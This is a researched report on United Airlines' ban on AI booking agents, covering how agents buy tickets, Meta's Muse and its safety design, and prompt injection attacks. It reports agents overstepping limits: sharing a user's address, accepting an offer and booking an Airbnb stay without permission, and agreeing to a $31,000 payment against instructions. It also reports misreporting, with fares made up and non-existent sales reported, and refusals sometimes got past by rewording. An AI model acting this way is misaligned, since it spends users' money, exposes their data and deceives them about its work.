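# United Airlines' ban on AI agents buying tickets

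## What United announced in November 2026

On 11 November 2026 United Airlines, one of the world's largest carriers, announced that customers may no longer use outside AI agents to book, change or manage its flights. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for a person by taking actions, such as filling in forms and paying. The ban covers United's website and app, as well as bookings that agents make through travel agencies and price-comparison sites. United cited the security of customers' accounts and federal aviation rules as its reasons. The day before, its chief executive, Scott Kirby, had given a commercial reason, saying he did not want to create another middleman.

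The change took effect immediately. On 11 November, United revised the terms of its website and app and its contract of carriage, the agreement with passengers that comes with every ticket, according to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*. Bookings that AI agents made before that date remain valid. Colhoun's *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* adds that United advises customers to check those reservations for errors. A customer whose AI agent books a United flight now risks losing the reservation without notice.

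Travel agencies may not let another company's AI agent handle United travel for their customers, and they need United's permission before using their own AI tools.

### The reasons United gave

Most of United's explanation concerned the customer's account. To buy a ticket in someone's name, an agent needs personal information and often credentials, such as a username, password, stored card or login session. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* quotes United's warning that sharing credentials with such assistants "can expose sensitive information", and that their actions may cause "unintended purchases, account changes, or use of MileagePlus miles". MileagePlus is United's frequent-flyer programme, so an agent with access to an account can spend something of value without using a bank card.

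That warning conflates two risks, leaks and mistakes. In a leak, someone who should not have the user's password or card number gets it. An agent can also make a mistake without any leak, by logging in with the user's permission and then doing the wrong thing. AFAR's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* gives the example of a nonrefundable ticket to LAN (Lansing, Michigan) for a traveller who wanted LAX (Los Angeles).

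United also argued that automated actions could break rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety, and its parent, the Department of Transportation (DOT). Its example was check-in, which it said "requires human acknowledgment that bags do not contain banned substances like explosives". O'Connell quotes the full sentence in *United is the first airline to ban bookings from Meta's AI agent*. CBS News paraphrased it as a rule that travellers verify the contents of their luggage in person, but United's claim was narrower, since a passenger can give a human acknowledgment by tapping a box on a phone at home.

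The argument is also narrower than the ban. United wrote only that agents' actions "have the potential to violate" regulations, and its one example concerns check-in, which comes after the sale. An agent that bought the ticket but left check-in to the passenger would avoid that problem. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* points out that United did not say federal authorities had banned AI-assisted booking.

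The rest of the release advised customers and appealed to other companies. United recommended its own app as the secure way to book trips, choose seats and change flights in bad weather, Yeni Şafak reported. In a passage quoted by Scripps News, it promised to update its Digital Trust Center, a set of help pages, with guidance for customers whose agent "takes an unintended action". According to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (2026), the resulting advice is to use AI for general planning and inspiration but keep passwords, card numbers and exact flight details away from agents, and anyone who has already shared such information should change the password immediately. United also said that leaders in banking and retail had taken similar steps, and encouraged other companies to consider their own protective measures.

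### Agents, Muse and Dots

A traveller who asks a chatbot for a nonstop flight to Cancún gets a list of options and perhaps a link, then opens the page, enters the passengers' names and pays. An agent can do those later steps too.

AFAR's writer tried both kinds of tool on that route, from Washington, in the days after United's announcement. Google's Gemini agent clicked through dozens of Google Flights screens and took 21 minutes to find a $767 fare on JetBlue. It stopped at the passenger-details page, asked for the information in the chat, typed it into the form, and stopped again to ask whether to go ahead. Google's AI Mode, a question-and-answer search, took less than ten seconds to find a flight that cost $138 less. It gave a link to the fare and left the booking to the writer. Meta's agent Muse found the same cheaper fare in three minutes. This is one search by one person, but it suggests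 that an agent isn't necessarily better than a chatbot at finding a flight, although it can also buy the ticket.

United still lets customers research and plan with AI tools that stay off united.com and out of the app. The analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that United fares also remain on Google Flights, Kayak and Hopper. Press accounts differ on whether agents may search United's website. Small (2026), in *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights*, wrote that agents can still browse the site to compare fares but cannot complete a purchase. Search Engine Journal, whose account is closer to the text of United's terms, reported that searching the site also requires written permission.

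The coverage repeatedly mentions two products. One is Muse, which Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched on 8 September 2026. Meta at first offered it only in the United States, and ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the minimum age as 18. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, suggests thinking of it as a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email or calendar on command. This is close to literally true. Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) explains that each Muse agent runs on its own virtual machine, an emulation of a personal computer in a data centre, so it can keep working while its user does something else. People give it instructions through an app or in WhatsApp. The basic version is free, and heavier users pay $20 or $100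 a month.

Muse can open a web browser, fill in forms and book travel. Meta says it asks for approval before steps such as a purchase. ETV Bharat's *Meta Launches Muse, A Personal AI Agent That Can Handle Tasks* (2026) reports that Muse can pay through Link, a service of the payments company Stripe that hides the real card number by creating a one-time card for each purchase. A separate system called Sentinel checks what Muse tries to do online.

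OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, presented its own agents, Dots, at its developers' conference on 29 September. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements among the tasks OpenAI says they can do. Like Muse, Dots work on a cloud computer with their own browser, and they can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. The two products are similar enough that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, accidentally called Dots "Muse" in an interview.

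Both companies say their systems use saved passwords without showing them to the AI model. If so, "sharing account credentials" is less risky than it sounds, and certainly less risky than pasting a password into a chat. But the customer still has to trust a company other than United to store the password. Hiding it from the model also doesn't prevent mistakes, because an agent that has logged in can spend miles whether or not the model saw the password.

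People already had some reason to worry about Muse in particular. Meta had delayed its release in April to make it more secure. Even in launch week, employees reported serious flaws, according to internal posts seen by Reuters. In one case, an agent asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. Muse later leaked a user's address online, which Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* mentions as the sort of embarrassment United would like to avoid.

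### A year of disputes over agents

United acted after a year in which the main fights over agents had been in online retail.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Amazon sues Perplexity, an AI search company, over an agent that shops on Amazon for its users |
| January 2026 | eBay adds "buy-for-me agents" to the automated tools that need its permission |
| 4 August 2026 | A federal appeals court rules in the Perplexity case |
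| 8 September 2026 | Meta launches Muse |
| 20 September 2026 | Amazon blocks Muse |
| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI presents Dots |
| October 2026 | JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, restricts agents |
| 11 November 2026 | United announces its ban |

Colhoun, relying on the trade publication Aviation Business News, calls United the first major US airline to impose such a restriction, and news.at's *United Airlines verbietet Buchungen durch KI-Agenten und droht mit Stornierung* describes it the same way. O'Connell's headline calls United the first airline of any kind to ban bookings by Muse, but the narrower claim is safer. United came late among large companies in general, and Engadget places it in a growing group with Amazon and JPMorgan Chase. United acknowledged this in its own release by referring to banking and retail.

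Other companies took the opposite approach in the same weeks. On the day of the ban, CNA's *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* reported that Walmart had formed a partnership with Muse and that the travel sites Expedia and Booking were working with OpenAI.

### Few bookings, and no approved agents

United had detected relatively few reservations by AI agents, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Travel Noire, and Small concludes that the ban is mostly about where air travel is headed. United has not explained how it recognises an agent, and the true number could be higher because an agent that uses the site through an ordinary browser may pass for a person.

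But figures from elsewhere make a very large hidden number unlikely. Engadget reports that AI agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides among the 320 million trips and deliveries Uber handled in the week of Halloween, or fewer than two in a million. The travel-technology publication PhocusWire's *United Airlines News* page lists a round-up of the industry's quarterly earnings calls under the headline "Big prospects, few bookings".

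Interest in agents is much wider than these numbers suggest. The market-research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the Muse app had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks. O'Connell cites a study by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which 64% of Americans used AI and 41% of those users had tried an agent, or roughly a quarter of the population. Most people who had tried agents were evidently not yet letting them buy things.

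At the time of the announcement, United's ban on "unauthorized" agents applied to every outside agent. United said in the accompanying FAQ that it did not yet work with any third-party agents and would update the page if that changed. Boris Kreiman, whose company builds AI agents, told O'Connell that unless United creates official access for verified assistants, a ban on unauthorized ones risks being a ban on all of them.

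The other large airlines did not join the ban. Delta told reporters that it supports some interactions with assistants that can properly authenticate themselves. American said that some AI tools could already help with ticket purchases, though it monitors automated traffic and may block it. Southwest had launched a ChatGPT plug-in on 6 October that searches for flights and sends customers to Southwest's website to pay.

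JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, was more sympathetic to United at a conference in New York on the day of the announcement. He feared that AI companies might one day charge airlines for the bookings they send. But he would still follow the customers, saying "we need to figure out how to meet them where they are", according to CNA's *JetBlue president says airlines should follow customers' lead on AI booking agents*. Islands reported that some critics accused United of a double standard because it had handed parts of its own customer care to AI over customers' objections.

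European airlines had not reacted publicly by 12 November, according to news.at. PhocusWire's list on 1 December included no United story published after 12 November, and so no later report of a cancelled booking or a first approved agent. The policy's terms had not changed since the original announcement when Islands described them in late November.

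## How an AI agent buys a ticket, and what can go wrong

Muse can buy a United ticket even though United never built anything for it to use. In *Population Two Arrives*, Gosschalk describes asking the agent to log into his United account and book a flight. Muse replied that United offered no direct connection for software, but that it could book through a web browser using his saved login, and then it did. Gosschalk writes for Arkose Labs, which sells tools for detecting automated visitors, so he has a reason to exaggerate what agents can do. But the purchase is easy to believe, since a browser and a login form are all a human customer needs.

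Agents like Muse run the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but in a loop. The software gives the model the current page, and the model chooses an action, such as clicking a button or typing a date. The software carries out the action and gives the model the resulting page. A flight booking can take dozens of these rounds. If the model misreads an early page and selects the wrong flight, the mistake can go uncaught through the rest of the booking, because every later page will look normal for that flight.

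### One purchase, from request to check-in

Suppose a traveller in Chicago asks an agent to book a flight to Los Angeles on Friday, returning on Sunday. On an airline's website, the purchase would go roughly like this:

| Step | What the agent reads | What it sends | What it needs from the traveller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The traveller's message and any saved preferences | Perhaps a question back | Cities, dates, budget, who is flying |
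| Search | Schedules and prices | Route, dates, number of passengers | Usually nothing more |
| Choice of fare | The price and conditions of each fare | The selected flights and fare | Views on cost, stops and refunds |
| Login | The sign-in page and any security challenge | Username and password | Saved credentials, sometimes a one-time code |
| Passenger details | A form | Legal name, date of birth, contact details | Those facts for every passenger |
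| Extras | Seat map, bag prices, insurance offers | A choice or refusal for each | Wishes about seats and luggage |
| Payment | The final price and terms | Card details, or an instruction to use miles | Approval and a means of payment |
| Confirmation | Booking reference and receipt | A report to the traveller | A check of names, dates and airports |
| Check-in | Passenger details and safety questions | Answers, including a declaration about bags | The passenger's own acknowledgment |

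An agent can get the traveller's request wrong before it opens a web page. Meta, in *Introducing Muse* (2026), advertises that its agent can act on details a person mentioned only once. This spares the traveller some questions, but a preference from an old trip may not suit the new one. Someone who types "Friday" late on a Thursday night could mean the next day or the Friday of the following week.

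An AI system may also search in different places than the traveller would. Bain & Company, a management consultancy, gave three major language models 60 prompts that asked for flights in the ten most relevant markets of three large European carriers, without naming an airline. The models went directly to airlines' websites only about 5% of the time, and they frequently sent the user to an online travel agency even when an airline was their first choice. A traveller who leaves the search to an AI agent may therefore get a ticket from a travel agency they have never used, and may have to go back to that agency to change it.

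When choosing a fare, the agent has to read conditions as well as prices. The cheapest ticket often rules out changes or a choice of seat, and an agent told to find the lowest price may click past a warning that would have stopped a person. It may also get the price wrong. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* carries a Reuters investigation of internal Meta posts about problems with Muse. Some employees reported that the agent had made up prices for products people bought, which cost them money.

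A cash ticket doesn't in itself require an airline account, but the agent has to log in if the traveller wants to use miles, a stored card or an existing reservation. Logging in may also require the traveller to be awake. According to the consumer group Travelers United, United's text or email has to go directly to the traveller, at the phone number or email address the airline has on file, and is valid for five minutes. An agent working overnight would miss that deadline unless it could read the message itself.

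The name entered on the passenger form has to match the passenger's identity document, and an agent that takes names from emails may enter Kate instead of Katherine. The airline then offers a series of extras, and the agent has to decline each unwanted one or the traveller will pay more than expected. By the time the agent reaches payment, the fare may have changed or the page may have timed out. If the agent tries again after an unclear error, it could buy the same trip twice.

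Finally, the agent can misreport the sale. The Straits Times reported that employees at Meta had complained that Muse told users about transactions that never occurred. Such an error is more serious for a flight than for a pair of shoes, because the traveller might not discover it until they reach the airport. Check-in comes after the sale and adds the declaration about dangerous goods on which United bases its regulatory argument.

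### Bain's booking tests

Bain also tried to get AI tools to make bookings with several major European and North American airlines, some full-service and some low-cost, and with two major online travel agencies. Its testers used plug-ins that connect to travel agencies, agents that operate a browser, and chatbot-generated links to airline pages. Bain found that no single tool could book reliably, though attempts at the travel agencies succeeded more often than those at the airlines.

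Some browser agents got far into the booking process, but they were slow and erratic and often needed a person to step in. They regularly stalled on basic parts of the page, such as the date calendar or the fare menu. Some repeated steps for 10 to 20 minutes without making progress, then gave up and sent the user to a travel agency or comparison site. Security measures also frequently stopped them, including CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from software) and requests for a second proof of identity.

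Bain counted an attempt as successful if the tool reached the payment page. Going further would have meant buying a ticket, but the measure is lenient. It leaves out payment and confirmation, and an attempt that reached the payment page with the wrong date would presumably still have passed. Bain also sells advice to companies, and it concludes that airlines urgently need to invest in systems that agents can use. The tests are more useful for learning where agents get stuck than for estimating how often bookings fail.

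Most of these failures are harmless to the customer. An agent that gets stuck on a calendar for 20 minutes wastes time, but it doesn't spend money or give anything away. United's concerns apply mainly to agents that can complete the task, as Muse did for Gosschalk, so those concerns become more relevant as agents improve.

### Three designs

Much depends on where the agent runs and how it reaches the seller.

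Perplexity's Comet is a browser that runs on the shopper's own computer. Search Engine Journal explains that it logs into the shopper's Amazon account and buys on their behalf, and that Perplexity's computers never connect to Amazon's. If a traveller has already signed into an airline's website in such a browser, the agent can use the open session without being given a password. The airline sees the customer's usual computer and internet connection. But the agent may also be able to reach the traveller's email, bank and anything else open in the same browser. The software may also send the contents of pages to an AI model elsewhere, so they aren't necessarily private even though the browser runs at home.

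OpenAI's similar product, the Atlas browser, launched for Macs in October 2025 and stopped working on 9 August 2026, when OpenAI moved the idea into ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* argues that a browser on the AI company's servers is a better design, because watching software click through a checkout saves the user little effort.

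Muse uses that second design, with its browser in Meta's cloud. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) notes that the user can still see the browser. However, the login has to be available to a computer the traveller doesn't own, and logging in can also be harder. Gosschalk points out that a customer who has used the same phone for five years will suddenly appear on unfamiliar hardware, perhaps in the wrong part of the country, which looks to an airline's security system like someone breaking into the account.

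In the third design, the seller provides an interface for software, so the agent doesn't need to operate a web page. Stripe demonstrates one version, called UCP, in *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*. The agent sends the seller a structured request and gets back the items and delivery options. If the shopper changes something, the agent sends another request and gets an updated order. To pay, the agent sends a token that stands in for the shopper's payment details, and the seller processes the payment through its existing system.

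An airline could offer flights, fares and seats in the same way. The agent would no longer have to work out which part of the screen opens the calendar, and the airline could decide which actions to offer. The airline could also give the agent limited, revocable access instead of having it use the traveller's password. The agent could still misunderstand the request and book the wrong Friday.

Meta's Muse connects to a service through its public interface, using credentials the user supplies, or uses a browser if the service has no such interface, according to The Paypers. Meta calls the direct links "connectors" and says it worked closely with each provider to build the first ones. United isn't among those providers, so Muse uses its website as a customer would.

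### How Meta built Muse

Meta published an unusually detailed account of the system on launch day, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, assumes that any agent of this kind will make mistakes and that someone will sometimes attack it through the material it reads. Sheasha says the company therefore designed the system to limit the damage from an agent already under attack.

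Meta divides each user's virtual machine into two parts. One part, the "runtime cell", contains the agent's main software, the user's working files and the tools the agent runs. Muse handles web pages, emails and other material that might be hostile there. The services that protect the user run outside the cell. Full administrator rights inside the cell give only ordinary rights outside it, so an attacker who took over the agent would still have to get past another barrier to reach the rest of the machine. Other models and classifiers, also outside the cell, check the main AI model's inputs and outputs for signs of an attack.

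One of the protected services, authd, holds the user's credentials, while the agent works with stand-ins that Meta calls surrogate tokens. Search Engine Journal quotes Meta's explanation that Sentinel swaps each stand-in for the real credential "at the network boundary", the point where data leaves the machine. Based on this description, when Muse logs into an airline's website, it submits a stand-in instead of the password, and Sentinel replaces it with the real password from authd. The airline receives an ordinary login, and the model never handles the password.

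Meta says that Sentinel must also approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and that Muse cannot override Sentinel. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks for an existing policy that authorises the action. Meta says it prompts the user for permission when needed.

As a separate safeguard, Muse asks the user to approve purchases. After approval, it may be able to pay by means other than the one-time card from Stripe's Link, since PPC Land reports that an independent inspection of Muse's code found three separate checkout paths. Meta also advertises Link's purchase protections, which include free returns and cover for damaged or lost items, but these seem better suited to parcels than to plane tickets.

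This design deals better with leaks than with mistakes. Sentinel can check that Muse has permission to send a booking to an airline, but it has no obvious way to detect that the traveller wanted a different airport. The confirmation before purchase could catch that error, but only if Muse describes the ticket accurately and the traveller reads the description.

### Who can see the password

When Amazon blocked Muse in September, one reason it gave was that the agent "appears to capture and store customer credentials". Meta had said at Muse's launch, twelve days earlier, that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and that shared credentials go into secure storage. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* contrasts this earlier statement with Amazon's charge, using the words "Meta claims otherwise".

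Amazon's and Meta's statements are compatible. Amazon accused Muse of capturing and storing credentials, and Meta says the system does store them. But Meta also says that the agent can't see them and that they stay in the user's virtual machine, not in a central store.

Meta itself may be able to see them. In the launch announcement, Meta promised a later version, Muse Confidential VM, which will encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This suggests that Meta could technically get into the current version. AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant* says that company policy restricts employees' access to users' data for now, but encryption doesn't enforce that policy. Meta has promised independent audits of the new design but has given no date.

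Neither Amazon nor Meta has proved its case. Search Engine Journal found on 22 September that Amazon had published no evidence for its accusation, such as a captured request, and that nobody outside Meta had checked Meta's account of the credential store. Meta had not publicly answered Amazon by then. An independent audit would settle the matter. Until then, the most likely position is that Muse cannot read the password, that Meta could if it broke its own rules, and that there is no evidence it has done so.

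United's warning about sharing credentials is therefore reasonable, but it applies equally to sharing them with people. An author at Travelers United who books trips for clients writes that some of the busiest have handed over their passwords and security questions, and that many executives authorise an assistant to use their accounts. Airlines have tolerated this for years. Muse differs mostly in scale, because a single company now holds logins for a very large number of people.

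Even when the password is hidden from an agent, the agent can still see what is in the account. According to The Paypers, Amazon complained that Muse could reach account pages and order history when a customer asked it to. In an airline account, an agent might find past and future trips, and perhaps the names of travelling companions. The customer can disconnect the agent later, but Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" what it has already seen.

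Attackers may not need the password either. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes a flaw in Muse's Mac app that the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed in September. Malicious software already on the computer could change a hidden setting, redirect the app's dictation traffic and capture the token that controls the agent. Wardle showed that someone who controlled Muse could get the location of the user's linked iPhone. Meta fixed the flaw within a day, and Wardle's demonstration didn't involve a shop or an airline. But an intruder who controls the agent can presumably tell it to use the logins it holds, however well the system hides them.

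Muse can also see things outside its cloud computer. Reuters worked with staff of the messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, to find out how the agent had read a Meta employee's encrypted messages. On an Android phone, Muse used its permission to see notifications. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with tools meant for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same requests. Meta's spokesman told Reuters that Muse can access other apps only with explicit permission. Apple has since restricted the laptop method.

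These tests matter for an airline login because one-time codes often arrive as notifications. An agent that can read the notifications on a traveller's phone can probably read the code too, so the airline can no longer treat a correct code as proof that the traveller is taking part.

### The Muse address incident

Muse disclosed a user's address to one buyer, according to the Associated Press account in the Los Angeles Times, *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Engadget's less detailed report said Muse had leaked the address "online", which made it sound as though the address had appeared on a public page.

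In late September, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse manage his listings on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for second-hand goods. Muse accepted an offer for a computer keyboard, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address, all without telling Robb. When the buyer arrived late that night, Muse messaged him from Robb's account: "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out. According to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, the buyer had driven for 30 minutes and left angry after waiting. Muse told Robb what it had done only after the buyer had left. The two men later made amends.

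Robb learned that the cause was a permission he had granted. When he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address, he had chosen "always allow". He had assumed that the agent would still ask before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

Muse had permission to use the information it sent, and no hack or stolen password was involved. The recipient would have needed the information if Robb had agreed to the sale, but he hadn't, and he didn't know he had given up the chance to refuse. A check like Sentinel's offers little protection here, because it checks for a standing permission, which Muse had. An airline customer who chose "always allow" for changes to a trip could make the same mistake.

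Other reports raise the possibility that Muse showed one customer's data to another, which would be a more worrying kind of leak. One Meta employee wrote that Muse had interrupted a conversation about fishing weather to give him balances at two financial companies, although he had never discussed banking with it. Others received messages about childcare and product orders that seemed to belong to someone else. Meta said that many of these messages were hallucinations, or text the model had made up, and that it had already dealt with the problem. Reuters could not establish whether the information was real. If it was, the separate virtual machines had failed to keep customers' data apart. If the messages were hallucinations, they didn't expose anyone's data, but an agent that makes up such details might also make up a fare.

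### Hidden instructions

A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text. An attacker can exploit this by putting a command in text that an agent will read. If the model follows the command, the agent acts on the attacker's behalf with the user's permissions. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

United controls most of the text on its website, so an attack on a traveller would more likely start somewhere else, perhaps with a false instruction in an email the agent reads while looking up the dates of a meeting. The agent could then follow that instruction when it uses the traveller's airline account. This is one reason agents can be unsafe to use even on a secure airline website.

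Meta assumes such attacks will happen. It trained Muse's model to be aware of them, and it pays outsiders up to $130,000 for demonstrating one that succeeds against a single user. Search Engine Journal found 39 uses of the words "risk", "attack", "attacker", "mistake", "untrusted" and "prompt injection" in Meta's engineering post about the launch, and none in its public announcement.

Early testers of Instinct, a rival invitation-only agent from a San Francisco start-up, demonstrated an attack by email, Gosschalk reports. In his own tests, both Instinct and Muse would log into his bank and transfer money, though they warned him to double-check the amount. He points out that this safeguard relies on the user having made the request. If the instruction came from an attacker's email, it isn't clear who would check it. He hadn't tried using an email attack to trigger a transfer, and he doesn't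 claim that it would work.

Gosschalk also found that repeatedly rewording a request sometimes overcame a refusal. But in other tests, both agents recognised fake financial websites, and Muse refused to fill in a form with an invented identity. His results are too informal to give a success rate for attacks, but they support United's decision to take the risk seriously. They don't show that an attacker has ever used an agent to get into an airline account.

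### Unintended purchases and lost miles

The evidence is strongest for United's warning about "unintended purchases". One Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable stay on Airbnb without permission, which Muse's confirmation step should prevent. Meta called the incidents that Reuters raised "isolated".

A different AI agent made a costlier mistake for Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a technology start-up. He asked it to help him get a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it agreed, against his instructions, to pay about $31,000 for a corporate sponsorship, according to *United Airlines Moves To Ban Use Of AI Agents In Booking Flights* (Burg, 2026). Heyneman said he didn't have the money. Muse made a similar but smaller mistake in Robb's experiment, seemingly suggesting to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set for another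 of his items. Meta acknowledged the agent's error to the Associated Press without further comment.

Both of these agents were negotiating, which leaves more room for improvisation than buying a ticket at a fixed price. Some travel tasks have also gone well. AI Central reports that one employee who tested Muse before its launch credited it with handling the itinerary and ground transport for a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. Gosschalk got a private office as well as his flight by asking for it from his car.

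A traveller can't learn from these stories how often Muse makes a mistake. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen posts about unwanted actions, many of them from a group for collecting complaints. By then people had downloaded the app more than 10 million times, and about a quarter of account holders were using it each day. Two dozen cases would be a tiny share of that activity, but most users have no reason to post on Meta's internal message boards, so the true number could be far higher.

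Even a rare mistake by an agent can leave an airline and a passenger disputing what the passenger agreed to. Shem Malmquist, who teaches aeronautics at Florida Institute of Technology, told Burg that an agent may make choices during a booking that the passenger can later plausibly deny authorising. He considered United's ban a "reasonable move" while the industry works on the problem. Who has to pay for such a ticket is a separate legal question.

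A one-time card can't protect a traveller's miles, so the traveller depends on the agent to recognise that spending them is a purchase and to ask permission first.

Gosschalk's bank test gives some reason to doubt that it will. Muse and Instinct both refused to enrol a credit card, apparently because they would have had to handle a Social Security number, yet both would transfer money. He argues that this is nearly backwards, since bank transfers are often irreversible and card customers have substantial protection against fraud. An agent that judges risk by how sensitive the data looks might see little danger in redeeming miles or cancelling a reservation, because neither requires new personal information. This is an inference from banking, however, and the reported cases involving Muse include an unwanted purchase and a disclosed address, but no lost miles or altered airline bookings.

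United has not given such a case either. When it announced the ban, it cited no incident on its own systems in which an agent had exposed a customer's data, bought the wrong ticket or spent someone's miles. It described only what "can" or "may" happen. So few agent bookings have been detected that a lack of incidents would be weak evidence of their safety.

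## What United's new rules forbid and allow

United justified its ban by citing the risks of sharing an account with software, but its published rules cover almost any outside software that acts for a customer, regardless of risk. They apply even to an agent that never sees the customer's password and asks before every purchase.

United changed both its website terms and its contract of carriage because an agent can buy a ticket directly from United or through a travel agency. The website terms apply when the agent uses united.com or the app. An agent that buys through a travel agency may never load a United page, but the ticket still comes with the contract of carriage. United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) describes restrictions "directly within our digital platforms and indirectly via travel agencies and aggregators" (aggregators are sites that collect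 fares from many sellers). United also published an FAQ in its Digital Trust Center that explains the restrictions to customers and includes instructions for travel agencies.

### The website terms

United's website terms restrict what they call "Automated Agents". Search Engine Journal summarises the definition as any software, service or feature that searches, books, buys or manages something on United's website or app with full or partial autonomy. The definition also covers software that extracts or copies data from the site or app. United's examples include AI assistants, bots, browser extensions, features built into browsers or apps, and scrapers (programs that copy data from web pages).

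Software can meet this definition without using an AI model. A script that checks every hour whether a fare has fallen would count, as would a browser extension that records the prices a customer views. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, warns that the ban's broad wording could also affect award search tools, which help frequent flyers find seats they can buy with miles. A tool that only searches can't make an unintended purchase, so United's main warning to customers hardly applies to it.

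An Automated Agent may not enter the site or app without United's prior written permission. The customer's consent is not enough, and Travel Noire notes that the rule applies even to travellers who have voluntarily given an agent their credentials. United also reserves the right to block or hinder an agent at any time, whether the customer, an AI company or someone else operates it.

United treats an agent's use of the site as acceptance of the terms by the user, by whoever runs the agent and by the person it acts for. Amazon's position was weaker when it blocked Muse in September, because it relied on conditions that bind the shopper rather than Meta. United's wording would bind Meta too, if a court accepted that a company can agree to terms through a visit by its software.

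A separate clause forbids anyone from using fares, schedules, availability or other data from United's site or app to "train, fine-tune, ground, evaluate ..." an AI model. The ban on grounding matters most to travellers. An AI system grounds an answer when it fetches outside material and bases the answer on it, as a chatbot does when it looks up today's price for a flight to Denver. A model that can look up current fares is far more useful to someone buying a ticket than one trained on last month's fares. The clause can therefore affect a chatbot that cannot book anything.

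The terms exempt search engines that index United's public pages, standard browsers that a person operates, and assistive technology such as screen readers. The browser exemption doesn't cover agent features built into the browser.

The exemption for search engines leaves a gap. United allows them to index its pages but prohibits using those pages to ground AI answers. A search company can index a United page about baggage fees and later use its index to write an AI answer about those fees. Search Engine Journal found nothing in the terms about answers produced this way.

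United did not put these rules in its robots.txt file, the public file where website owners ask automated visitors to avoid certain pages. On 14 November, the file named no AI crawlers or agents, so a developer who checked only that file would not have learned of the ban.

### The contract of carriage

The contract of carriage uses a different term, "AI Agent", and its definition applies wherever the customer buys the ticket. In the text Schlappig quotes, an AI Agent is software or a service that "takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a passenger to "discover, search for, book, purchase, ticket, service or manage" anything United offers. Servicing a ticket means dealing with it after the sale. The definition includes AI-enabled browsers, stand-alone agents, and assistants inside search engines, messaging apps and social networks. It also includes outside assistants that connect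 to United through a travel agency's interface.

This is new, as the January 2025 version of United Airlines' *Contract of Carriage Document* (2025) had no entry for AI agents among its definitions. Under that version's opening terms, a passenger agrees to the contract by buying a ticket or accepting transportation, so a traveller is bound by the rules even without having read them.

Rule 6.J.6 prohibits using AI agents to "make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy any other product or service. United added it to a list of prohibited practices that previously dealt with ways of getting around its prices. One is hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller who wants to fly from Chicago to Los Angeles buys a cheaper ticket from Chicago to San Diego with a change of planes in Los Angeles, and ends the trip there. Another is throwaway ticketing, in which a traveller buys a return ticket because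 it costs less than a one-way ticket, then doesn't use the return flight.

A third practice on the list is back-to-back ticketing. View from the Wing's *United Airlines Quietly Cracks Down On Buying Multiple Tickets To Save Money* explains that travellers used to combine two cheap round trips to avoid a Saturday-night stay requirement. Earlier in 2026, United widened its ban on the practice to cover any use of two or more tickets to undercut its fares. The post argues that the new wording is vague and that people buy separate tickets all the time.

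The rule on AI agents is also broad, but it doesn't depend on price, so a customer breaks it even if their agent pays the highest fare on the plane. It may be harder to enforce than the rule against hidden-city ticketing, because the airline can see when a traveller misses the second flight, while an agent's booking may look like anyone else's.

Rule 5.H lists reservations that AI agents made, changed or serviced among the improper bookings that United will cancel without notice. Because the rule covers changes, someone who personally bought a ticket to Denver could put the whole reservation at risk by asking Muse a week later to move it to an earlier flight.

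Press accounts differ slightly on how firm this threat is. Search Engine Journal and Travel Noire report that United says it "will" cancel such bookings, while Colhoun describes cancellation as a right United has reserved. The difference is small in practice, because United can only cancel the bookings it recognises. In either case, a customer may get no warning. Any refund would depend on the fare conditions and federal refund rules.

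United also reserves the right to impose penalties as severe as the forfeiture of miles for prohibited booking practices, according to news.at. For a frequent flyer with a large balance, that could be a much heavier penalty than a cancelled flight. United also warns customers that an agent might spend their miles by accident.

### Approval by the traveller

Both documents cover agents that a person supervises. The contract's definition applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions", and the website terms have a similar provision. The rules therefore cover an agent that asks for confirmation on every page as well as one that works while the traveller sleeps.

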